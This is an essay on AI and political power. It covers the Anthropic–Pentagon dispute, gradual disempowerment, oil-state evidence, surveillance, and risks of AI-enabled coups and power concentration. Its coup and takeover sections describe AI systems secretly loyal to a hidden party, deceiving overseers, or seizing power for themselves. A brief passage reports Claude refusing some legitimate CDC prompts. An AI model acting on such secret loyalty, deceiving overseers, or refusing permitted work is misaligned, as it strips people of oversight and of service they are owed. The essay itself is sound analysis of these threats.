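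In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

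Anthropic sued in two courts because the department relied on two different statutes. The courts' first rulings, in March and April, reached opposite results. MeriTalk reported that under these rulings Anthropic could work with other federal agencies but not the Pentagon, and that defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had punished it without a proper chance to respond. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, which it produced after taking two of the three measures. It had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

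On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the other statute. The majority found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

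The best argument for the government is that it answers to voters, who can remove a president but not Anthropic's management. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the military and refuse its business. But AFPI argues that a company can't reasonably expect both to become embedded in military systems and to keep a private veto over lawful operations. If ten suppliers each imposed their own limits, a commander would have to follow ten policies that nobody had voted for.

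The supplier's judgement may also be part of the product. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the standard commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. At a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that the model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

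Anthropic's best answer is that it never claimed a right to command the army. It said that the department makes military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help replace Claude with another supplier's model. Hegseth himself said there were many other vendors. A company that refuses to sell its product for two purposes isn't governing the buyer if the buyer can go elsewhere. Anthropic set the limits because it thought that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do for surveillance.

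The government has the better claim to decide how the army fights, and it could have acted on that claim by ending the contract. Judge Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its vendor. But authority over the army doesn't include authority to punish a company for refusing the government's terms or criticising them in public. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other US companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands if the appeals ruling stands. The appeals court's majority saw the exclusion as a way of managing risk. That reasoning fits a ban on Claude in the Pentagon's own systems much better than Hegseth's original ban on all business with Anthropic.

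Anthropic's position would be weaker if every leading developer adopted the same limits. The department would then be unable to get a comparable model elsewhere, and a few companies would in effect be making military policy.

Congress has a better claim than Anthropic or the Pentagon to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. If Congress banned both, "all lawful uses" would no longer cover them and Anthropic wouldn't need its own restrictions. If Congress expressly allowed them, Anthropic could still refuse to sell Claude for those purposes, but it could no longer argue that Congress had not considered them.

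## Whether governments still need their citizens when machines do the work

Congress would be unlikely to pass a law on autonomous weapons if its members had no reason to care what voters thought, and the law would bind the army only if officials and soldiers obeyed it. Both conditions depend partly on popular leverage, the influence citizens have because rulers need their work, taxes, military service or obedience. In 1971, while the army was drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam, the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18. Campaigners had argued that people old enough to fight were old enough to vote.

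Several writers fear that AI will take this leverage away. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Rulers respond to the people whose cooperation they need.
2. At present they need most of their citizens, as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
3. AI could take over most of these roles.
4. Control of AI would then matter more to a ruler than popular support.
5. So governments could go on holding elections while responding less and less to what voters want.

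All of this can happen without anyone planning it. A sudden seizure of power by a small group is a separate danger, though it would be easier if citizens had little leverage over their government.

### The arithmetic of staying in power

Selectorate theory explains why the number of people a leader depends on should affect how the leader governs. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. Leaders can reward their supporters with private goods, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods, such as courts and clean water, which benefit everyone.

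Suppose a ruler has $100 billion to spend. A ruler who depends on 10 million people can give each of them $10,000, while one who depends on 1,000 people can give each $100 million. Suppose also that $20 billion would pay for clinics and clean water worth $3,000 to every resident. If the first ruler funds these services and hands out the remaining $80 billion, each supporter gets $8,000 in cash and $3,000 in services, or $11,000 instead of $10,000. The second ruler's supporters would each give up $20 million for the same $3,000 in services, so that ruler has no reason to fund them, even though they would be worth $150 billion in a country of 50 million people.

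In general, a programme that costs C and is worth v to each person is better for supporters than cash if v is greater than C/W, where W is the size of the winning coalition. In this example, the programme and cash are worth the same to each supporter when the coalition has about 6.7 million supporters.

The theory also predicts that members of a small coalition will be loyal if they are easy to replace. Suppose the 1,000 supporters come from a selectorate of 10 million, and a challenger would pick new supporters at random. Someone who defects then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a place in the next coalition, so the ruler can pay supporters far less than $100 million each and keep the rest. In a democracy where the winner needs half the selectorate, a defector's chance is one in two, so support costs more.

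The statistical evidence for the theory is less clear than its arithmetic. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reported in 2008 that many of its main results disappeared once they controlled properly for democracy, which suggests that coalition size had been a proxy for other features of democratic countries.

AI could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a government needs to ignore an election result, or to ignore the public between elections. Today a government that stopped listening to voters would still need millions of people to turn up for work, pay tax and carry out orders. If machines did the work and carried out the orders, it might need only a few thousand engineers, officers and data-centre owners.

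### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to economies and cultures as well as states. Disempowerment here means a lasting loss of people's ability to influence the decisions that shape their lives. The paper argues that all three systems have served people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also can't run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far.

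In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to paying for labour. People can buy things mainly because they earn wages. If AI did the work, most people would have less to spend, and so less say over what the economy produced, unless governments redistributed income on an enormous scale. Competition speeds up the move to AI, because a firm that insists on human decisions may lose to one that lets AI decide. Students and employers might also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to have soon.

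Culture has depended on people to believe ideas and pass them on, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, select and read cultural material could remove that limit. The paper's example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread mostly through people who found it fascinating, so it is a weak example of culture that no longer depends on them.

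According to the paper, a government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its people, and one with automated police and soldiers doesn't have to worry that they will refuse an order. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, citizens may need other AI systems to tell them what the laws mean.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to check the economy shifts the burden onto the state. If automation makes people poor, voters can make the state redistribute the profits. Suppose a government does this by taxing AI companies and paying every adult an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for money instead of funding it, and the government could threaten to stop paying. Meanwhile, the companies could spend part of their profits on lobbying for lower taxes and on advertising that makes automation popular, and any success would bring them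 more money to spend. Regulating AI's influence on culture has a similar problem, since it gives the state more control over what citizens read.

This is a good reason not to treat a basic income as a complete solution, but it doesn't show that redistribution makes people worse off. People without wages would have no economic leverage with or without a basic income, but with one they would at least have some money.

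The paper describes a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. He uses domination mainly to mean illegitimate power that AI systems actually use over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives, and disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. An AI system could hold great power without causing all three. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

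That conclusion counts against absolute disempowerment more than against the argument from leverage. Bales writes about AI systems that seize power for themselves and sets aside cases in which some people use AI to gain power over others. Even if humans still made every important decision, citizens could lose most of their leverage if the people making those decisions no longer needed everyone else.

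The argument also assumes that AI will keep improving without interruption, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies as an assumption that gradual disempowerment scenarios share. The assumption isn't safe, because mass unemployment in a country where people can still vote could easily produce a government that restricts data centres or taxes them so heavily that nobody builds more. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that countries which hold back will fall behind those that don't. That seems plausible for armies, but less so for hairdressing or local government, where a country can stay inefficient for a long time without being conquered.

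### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies invest in people partly because healthy, educated people produce more. If AI could do nearly all their work, powerful organisations would lose that reason to pay for schools, hospitals or wages. The essays take their name from the "resource curse", the tendency of oil-rich states to neglect their citizens. In an earlier version, Drago compared AI that can match people at every task to coal or oil, arguing that only very wealthy organisations can develop it and a few of them will control it.

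Kulveit and colleagues think everyone might lose control, including the rulers. In the scenario Drago and Laine describe in *The Intelligence Curse*, the people at the top keep control and have no reason to share the proceeds. In their introduction, Drago and Laine reject the view that this is inevitable and call for stronger democratic institutions and technology that keeps people economically useful.

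An oil field can produce income for decades with a small workforce, while AI chips need replacing every few years through a long international supply chain. A ruler living on AI income would therefore still depend on a lot of people, though many of them might live in Taiwan or the Netherlands and have no vote in the ruler's country. Even so, oil states are the best available evidence about governments that don't need their citizens' money.

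### Does oil money weaken democracy?

The usual explanation of the resource curse is the rentier effect. A government with plenty of oil income can keep taxes low, spend generously and buy off opponents, so fewer people demand a say in how it governs. It can also pay its soldiers well. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) found that among countries under authoritarian rule in 1960 or at independence, none with a high income from oil and gas had made a lasting move to democracy. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which Ross cites, also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

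Such comparisons can mislead, since Saudi Arabia differs from Portugal in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, democracy tended to decline as resource income rose in eight, tended to increase in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. Their statistical model of 163 countries, which allowed for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide trends, linked more oil to slightly more democracy.

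Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, ran the same model on the same data and reached a different conclusion. Their first criticism was that a country's own past is the wrong comparison. Oil states did become a little more democratic after the 1970s, but states without oil became much more democratic, and a study that looks only at the oil states misses this difference.

Their second criticism was that a model that treats the past two centuries alike obscures any effect oil has had since the 1970s. No country produced an economically significant amount of oil before 1918, and foreign companies took most of the profits from developing countries' oil until a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, authoritarian states with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate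 of those with it. When Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil on democracy change around 1980, the effect after that date was negative.

The size of the effect depends heavily on when the change is assumed to have happened. In one version of the model, a large rise in oil income (about $2,600 per person) lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross admit that they can't prove nationalisation caused the change. Haber and Menaldo were probably wrong that there is no curse, but Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within the producing countries after 1984, or perhaps 4.5% if it affects only dictatorships.

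Falling oil production also tests the theory. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries from ten years before their oil output peaked to twenty years after. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the average for the group. Fifteen years after it, they had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to that trend, and by about 13 points among countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, pro-democracy protests became more common, and elections became more competitive. The timing fits the theory well, though the countries remained much less democratic than those that had never had oil.

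A field experiment by Laura Paler, which Ross describes, also provides some direct evidence on taxation. It compared a "taxation" treatment with a "windfall" treatment in the Indonesian district of Blora. Only participants in the taxation group monitored public officials more closely afterwards.

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to protect dictators only once nationalisation sent the profits to governments. Private companies collect most of the profits from AI today. A government that taxed them heavily to support its citizens would look more like an oil state of the 1980s than one of the 1950s. But a government that left the profits alone would depend on a few companies for growth and campaign money, while its citizens would have little to bargain with. The research on oil doesn't show which of these is worse for voters.

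### Norway and Qatar

Norway had been a democracy for decades when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. It saves the state's oil and gas income in a public fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year.

Other evidence also suggests that strong democracies can cope with oil. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares each of 12 countries with a weighted average of similar countries that had no oil boom. Oil reduced democracy in the long run in most of the 12, but not in those already highly democratic. Researchers at the University of Sussex and the University of Copenhagen followed 1,255 leaders from 1950 to 2010 and found that giant oil discoveries protected leaders from removal only in countries where democracy was failing. Ross's review draws more cautious conclusions about democracies because few of them have much oil.

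But a windfall can damage a democracy without ending it. Ross cites a study of Brazilian towns, which found that a 10% rise in federal transfers to a town increased the corruption auditors detected by 10 to 12 percentage points and drew less educated candidates for mayor. Voters could still remove a bad mayor, but they had worse candidates to choose from.

Norway suggests that a government can keep responding to voters when it needs less of their money, but it doesn't show what would happen if the government hardly needed them at all. Norwegians still pay high taxes and do nearly all the work, and the army conscripts both men and women. Qatar might be a better comparison for a fully automated country, because citizens are only about a tenth of the population and foreigners do most of the work. The state gives citizens free schooling, health care and well-paid public jobs, but they can't vote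 out the emir.

Qatar's government hardly needs its citizens' labour but supports them lavishly, which counts against the bleakest version of the intelligence curse. Those citizens have little political influence, however. The foreign workers have even less, although they are indispensable, and this shows a gap in the first premise. Enslaved people in the American South were indispensable to cotton planters too. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse to cooperate and the ruler can't easily force them. AI could therefore weaken citizens long before it does their jobs, by making coercion easier.

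### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best-known study of this possibility is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They matched Chinese government contracts for facial recognition software with records of local protests in the 2010s. Local authorities bought more of the software after unrest, and unrest then declined.

Protests die down for many reasons, so the decline alone is weak evidence that facial recognition reduced them. The economists therefore looked at how protests varied with the weather. People are more likely to gather when it is dry, but this effect was weaker in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software, including products for commercial customers, which suggests that surveillance helped China's AI industry as well as its police.

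These results are about technology from before chatbots could read and summarise millions of messages. In a follow-up study, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition, above all in years of unrest. In November 2022, China had large protests against its Covid restrictions in cities full of cameras. The police used phone data to track down some of the protesters, but within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. The cost of the restrictions and the spread of the virus may have mattered more than the protests. Still, the cameras hadn't stopped people from gathering, and the government didn't simply ignore the protests.

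Surveillance used to require many people, as Page (2026) describes in *AI and democracy*. Near the end of the East German regime, the Stasi had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, or roughly one watcher for every 60 people. An AI agent could watch each citizen at a fraction of the cost.

The East German regime lost control in 1989 even though the Stasi knew who its opponents were. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while thousands of armed police and soldiers stood ready. Nobody gave the order to shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The regime no longer had people who were willing to use force on that scale, or a Soviet government that would back them. If that is typical, machines that carry out violence would weaken citizens' leverage more than machines that watch them.

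### AI on the citizens' side

Page, an economist, also thinks that AI could strengthen citizens by making expertise cheap. People could check a politician's claim within seconds and compare it with the politician's earlier statements. In 2016, activists in Brazil launched a project whose software, Rosie, searches the expenses of members of parliament for suspicious claims and publishes them. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants, in which researching political questions with AI made people better at telling true information from false.

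The gains in that experiment were about as large as those from an ordinary internet search. AI may reach people who wouldn't bother to search, but the result doesn't suggest a large shift of power towards voters. Knowing that a politician has lied also helps only if voters, courts or colleagues can do something about it. Page's hopeful scenario depends on AI models serving their users and on the companies that make them having little central influence over the content, because a citizen who checks a minister's claims with a chatbot is relying on whoever trained it.

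### Acting before the leverage is gone

Citizens in democracies still have nearly all the leverage they have ever had. They could use it now to tax AI companies, acquire a public stake in them, or limit what the police may automate. There seems to be little reason to wait if people can already see the danger coming.

Kulveit and colleagues favour such measures, including taxes on income from AI and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Companies will try harder to avoid a rule the more money it costs them. People may also not notice their loss of influence until late, because it could be gradual and coincide with rising incomes and better public services.

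Later governments can weaken even a good law. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, the governor vetoed about half the money, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depended on the legislature's annual budget, like any other spending. The dividend has shrunk but not disappeared, because Alaskans can still vote and the issue has dominated state politics ever since. Residents of an automated country would probably want stronger legal protection than Alaskans had.

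Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971 and stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Pensioners no longer work or serve in the army, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. On a crude reading of the first premise, governments would have begun to neglect both groups.

A defender of the argument can reply that young people still work and that pensioners have children who do. More importantly, a vote has force because clerks count it honestly, judges enforce the result, and soldiers won't help a government that ignores it. Rulers need those people too, and AI could replace them. So norms have a force of their own, but they depend on people who hold them, and a government that automates its courts and army would lose some of those people. Replacing police officers, unlike replacing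 cotton pickers or call-centre staff, removes people who could refuse an unlawful order. If their replacements can also refuse, it matters a great deal who decides which orders they refuse.

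## The danger of a few seizing power and the danger of wide access

Soldiers can stop a seizure of power by carrying out orders slowly or not at all. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to pull lawmakers out of the chamber. The soldiers didn't, and the lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it gave some of the credit to soldiers and police officers who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

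A very small group with obedient AI could take power without winning many people over, because machines might carry out its orders in full. The opposite danger is that powerful AI reaches so many people that one of them uses it to kill on a huge scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists destructive technologies and the concentration of power as separate challenges. They are hard to handle separately because keeping advanced AI in a few hands protects against terrorists but makes a seizure of power easier.

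### What counts as extreme

Extreme power concentration means that a very small group makes the important decisions about humanity's future. Under Stead and Hobbs's stricter definition, AI must have enabled the group to acquire its power, the group must severely disempower most people, and the new order must sustain itself so well that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Ordinary inequality falls far short of this. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%, according to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A dictatorship in one country also falls short. Kim Jong Un has almost unlimited power over 26 million North Koreans, but he depends on trade with China and can't give orders to South Koreans.

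In a takeover by AI systems, no human group rules. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares this step by step with a coup in which AI obeys a small group and seizes power for them. Both begin when people build superhuman AI, but in a takeover the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and it seizes power for itself. Better alignment would make a takeover less likely, but it could make a coup more tempting, because a would-be dictator would have less reason to fear that the AI would betray them.

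Some researchers think a takeover is the more urgent danger. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, put the risk of one within a year at closer to 10% than 1% in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Among those who worry about human rulers, Hadshar writes in *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the article, some fear a handful of rulers and others fear hundreds or thousands. Some expect a company head or a head of state to seize power deliberately, while others expect power to concentrate mainly through economic forces, much as in the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

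### Could it be permanent?

If a few people seized power, almost everyone else would lose any say in how they were governed. That would be a serious injustice even if the rulers were kind, and there is little reason to expect that they would be. People willing to seize power may have other bad traits, and secure rulers have no need to keep their promises. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

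The Khmer Rouge lost power because Vietnam invaded. Other dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, or when workers went on strike and soldiers changed sides. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could prevent a dictatorship from ending in any of these ways. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Strikes would achieve nothing if machines did the work, and AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death. Advocates therefore compare extreme power concentration with human extinction, and not just with bad government. Davidson has argued that one person taking over the world might be worse than a takeover by AI.

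80,000 Hours considers some reasons for hope but doesn't find them very convincing. AI might create so much wealth that the rulers could make everyone rich at little cost to themselves. Rulers who could never lose power would also have less reason to censor or torture anyone, though they might still do so out of spite or fanaticism.

The most speculative part of the argument is that a small group could hold power permanently. The machines would have to keep obeying the rulers for generations, and the rulers would have to avoid fighting each other. After Stalin died in March 1953, his colleagues fought over power, and by the end of the year they had executed Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. But that fight didn't bring Soviet citizens free elections, so a split among the rulers wouldn't necessarily help anyone else.

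It is also easy to call a loss of control permanent too soon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people can delegate a great deal to AI and still keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. It defines disempowerment as permanent only when there is no realistic way to reverse it.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

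Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as military research, political strategy and hacking. Such AI was far beyond the systems that existed when the report was written in April 2025. The report identifies three risk factors, which depend on concentrated compute to very different degrees.

**Open loyalty to a leader.** A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey that leader. This might happen without a plot. Forethought imagines a military that rushes to buy robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Even well-meaning developers would face a hard problem, because a machine that refuses unlawful orders has to judge what is lawful, perhaps during a constitutional crisis.

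This risk depends on how much of the state the government automates and what rules it sets, and hardly at all on who owns the chips. A government could buy its robots from five competing companies and still require every robot to put the president's orders first.

Like a human spy, an AI system could appear to serve an army or a ministry while being secretly loyal to someone else. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company would be best placed to arrange this, especially if AI had replaced most of the staff who might notice. In 2025, deceptive models were crude and fairly easy to catch. Better AI could make the deception harder to detect, but it could also improve the tools for detecting it.

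Concentrated compute matters indirectly here. A government with several independent suppliers could use one company's models to inspect another's. If one developer were far ahead, inspectors would be checking its models with weaker ones. But a cloud company that only rents out chips would have no obvious way to shape its customers' models.

**Exclusive access.** A few people might have AI for planning, persuasion or weapons research that nobody else could match. Unlike the two kinds of loyalty, this wouldn't require the army or the government to have adopted AI first. It is the risk that depends most on compute. Rising training costs reduce the number of developers, a government might pool a country's chips in a single project, and a leading developer could use its profits to buy more chips.

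Forethought roughly estimates that one project in 2030 might run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI system, if AI systems became as efficient as the human brain in the computation they need. Each copy could work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The efficiency assumption is a large one. Whether or not it holds, a rival with a tenth of the computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model.

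Access can also narrow within a company. Executives could keep the most dangerous models to themselves on security grounds and decide which projects get chips. If AI systems took over the research, hardly anyone else would know what the company could do. Spreading the world's chips among more companies wouldn't prevent this, although it would leave each company's leaders with less computing power to misuse.

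So far, no developer seems to have a long lead. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed models on general tests, although those tests don't cover models that companies keep to themselves. An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

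One country or company might gain control without a coup by outgrowing everyone else, a possibility 80,000 Hours also discusses. Take a country with a quarter of the world's output that grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. Its output starts at a third of everyone else's, and that ratio rises by about 26% a year, so the country would produce 99% of world output in roughly 25 years. That is a long time to keep a monopoly on AI, because other countries would have strong reasons to copy the technology, steal it or refuse to sell the country what it needs.

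### An estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post published through Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The post assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend.

Most of the risk comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can notice and stop a company that is becoming too powerful.

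The figures are partly gut estimates and partly the output of a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Models of this kind can be very sensitive to small changes in their inputs, and few people could say whether the chance of an unprecedented event is 60% or 70%. For example, if a route to power has five steps and each has a 60% chance of succeeding, the whole route has about an 8% chance. Raising each guess to 70% more than doubles the result, to 17%, and lowering each to 50% cuts it to 3%.

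The 23% estimate is also conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and developers aligning it. Someone who gave the first a 70% chance, and the second a 60% chance if the first happened, would multiply 23% by both figures and get about 10%. The estimate also excludes rule by a junta of a hundred people, though life might be much the same for its subjects.

The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because it rests on reasons that other people can check. President Trump's order against Anthropic, for example, shows how quickly a government can act against a company. The autocracy route looks harder for now, since Chinese companies hold so little of the world's AI computing power. But the estimate covers the rest of the century, and the distribution of chips could change a lot in that time.

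### Bostrom's case for central control

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has mostly drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs need materials that only governments have managed to produce, and Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb at home.

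Part of the argument concerns states, which might gain by striking first. The part most relevant to wide access runs roughly like this:

1. If technology keeps advancing, it will probably at some point put mass destruction within reach of a great many people.
2. Among so many people, a few will want to cause it, even at the cost of their own lives.
3. Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting in secret.
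4. So devastation becomes extremely likely unless governments gain that ability.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. If it does, he thinks the most general protection would be much stronger global governance and extremely effective preventive policing. The extreme version is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears cameras and microphones, and software scans for suspicious behaviour. He acknowledges that a despot could use such a system to stay in power.

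The second premise is hard to deny. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause mass death, and they had money and trained scientists. In 1993 they tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo and, as far as anyone knows, infected nobody. Their 1995 nerve gas attack on the subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but they had hoped to kill far more. They lacked skill, which advanced AI could provide.

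Governments have an advantage against dangerous uses of AI that they wouldn't have against a home-made bomb, because training a leading model takes so many chips that it happens in very large data centres. If the finished model stays there, its owner can monitor requests and cut off dangerous customers. A regulator could then watch a few dozen sites instead of billions of people, which makes concentrated compute a possible alternative to the panopticon.

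80,000 Hours mentions other possible benefits of concentration. A developer without rivals would have less reason to neglect safety, and if one country held all the power, great powers could no longer go to war with each other. But until someone has won, rivals who expect a permanent winner have more reason to take risks, cheat or attack first.

Central control also has to be nearly complete. Inspecting large data centres does little about a model people have already downloaded, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training it. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, so restricting the closed models delays wide access to their capabilities by only about half a year unless governments also restrict open releases. Theft of a closed model could shorten that delay. Christiano thinks security at leading developers is too weak to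 keep a very powerful system from leaking, and wants them to pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

Who would be in charge also matters. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight could make it harder for company leaders to seize power but easier for officials. If nonplus is right that most of the risk involves heads of government, giving one government all the chips could do more harm than good. Forethought advises against a single national AI project unless other risks make it necessary.

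### How good defences would have to be

A simple calculation shows why wide access worries people who think like Bostrom. Suppose a billion people have an AI system that could help with mass murder, and one in 100 million of them tries to use it that way each year. That makes 10 attempts a year, or 100 in a decade. If defences stop each attempt with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds within the decade is 1 − s^100.

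| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of at least one success in ten years |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 1% |

The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows how hard the task is. Even defences that stop 99 attacks out of 100 would probably fail. If only 10,000 people had access and they were no more dangerous than average, there would be one attempt every 10,000 years. This calculation leaves out the possibility that those 10,000 people, or the few who command them, use their advantage to rule everyone else.

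The share of attacks that defences can stop also varies by field, and AI can help both attackers and defenders. A company that finds a flaw in its software can send a fix to a billion devices within days, although some owners won't install it. Biological defences take longer to deploy. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, but most countries had not authorised a vaccine before December. Giving everyone the same AI could therefore be fairly safe in one field and disastrous in another.

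### Better defences and quicker recovery

In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues for speeding up technologies that favour defenders, so that a larger share of attacks fail. His examples include air filters, vaccines, early warning of epidemics and secure software. He thinks societies that are easy to defend can safely stay decentralised, and mentions Switzerland, where mountains have long hindered invaders. Air filters also have an advantage over Bostrom's police, because they work without anyone having to decide whom to trust with power.

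Buterin wants many groups to have power over AI, but he doesn't assume that competition alone will keep them in balance. Trying to keep Ethereum decentralised made him worry that a balance among many AI developers would be unstable. In a 2025 follow-up essay, he considered temporary limits on industrial-scale computing as a last resort.

His approach works only if defence can beat attack in every field where one failure would be catastrophic, and if the defences are in place before they are needed. Fitting air filters in most of the world's schools, offices and trains would take years, even if everyone agreed to pay for them. Until then, Bostrom's supporters have a reasonable case for holding back the most dangerous capabilities.

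The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the idea that governments can keep powerful AI scarce for long. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that knowledge of how to build models is widespread and the cost of matching any given model keeps falling. A policy that depends on scarcity can fail as soon as one developer refuses to comply. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience through many overlapping protections close to where attacks do damage. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether they are a salesman or a fraudster, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud across millions of messages.

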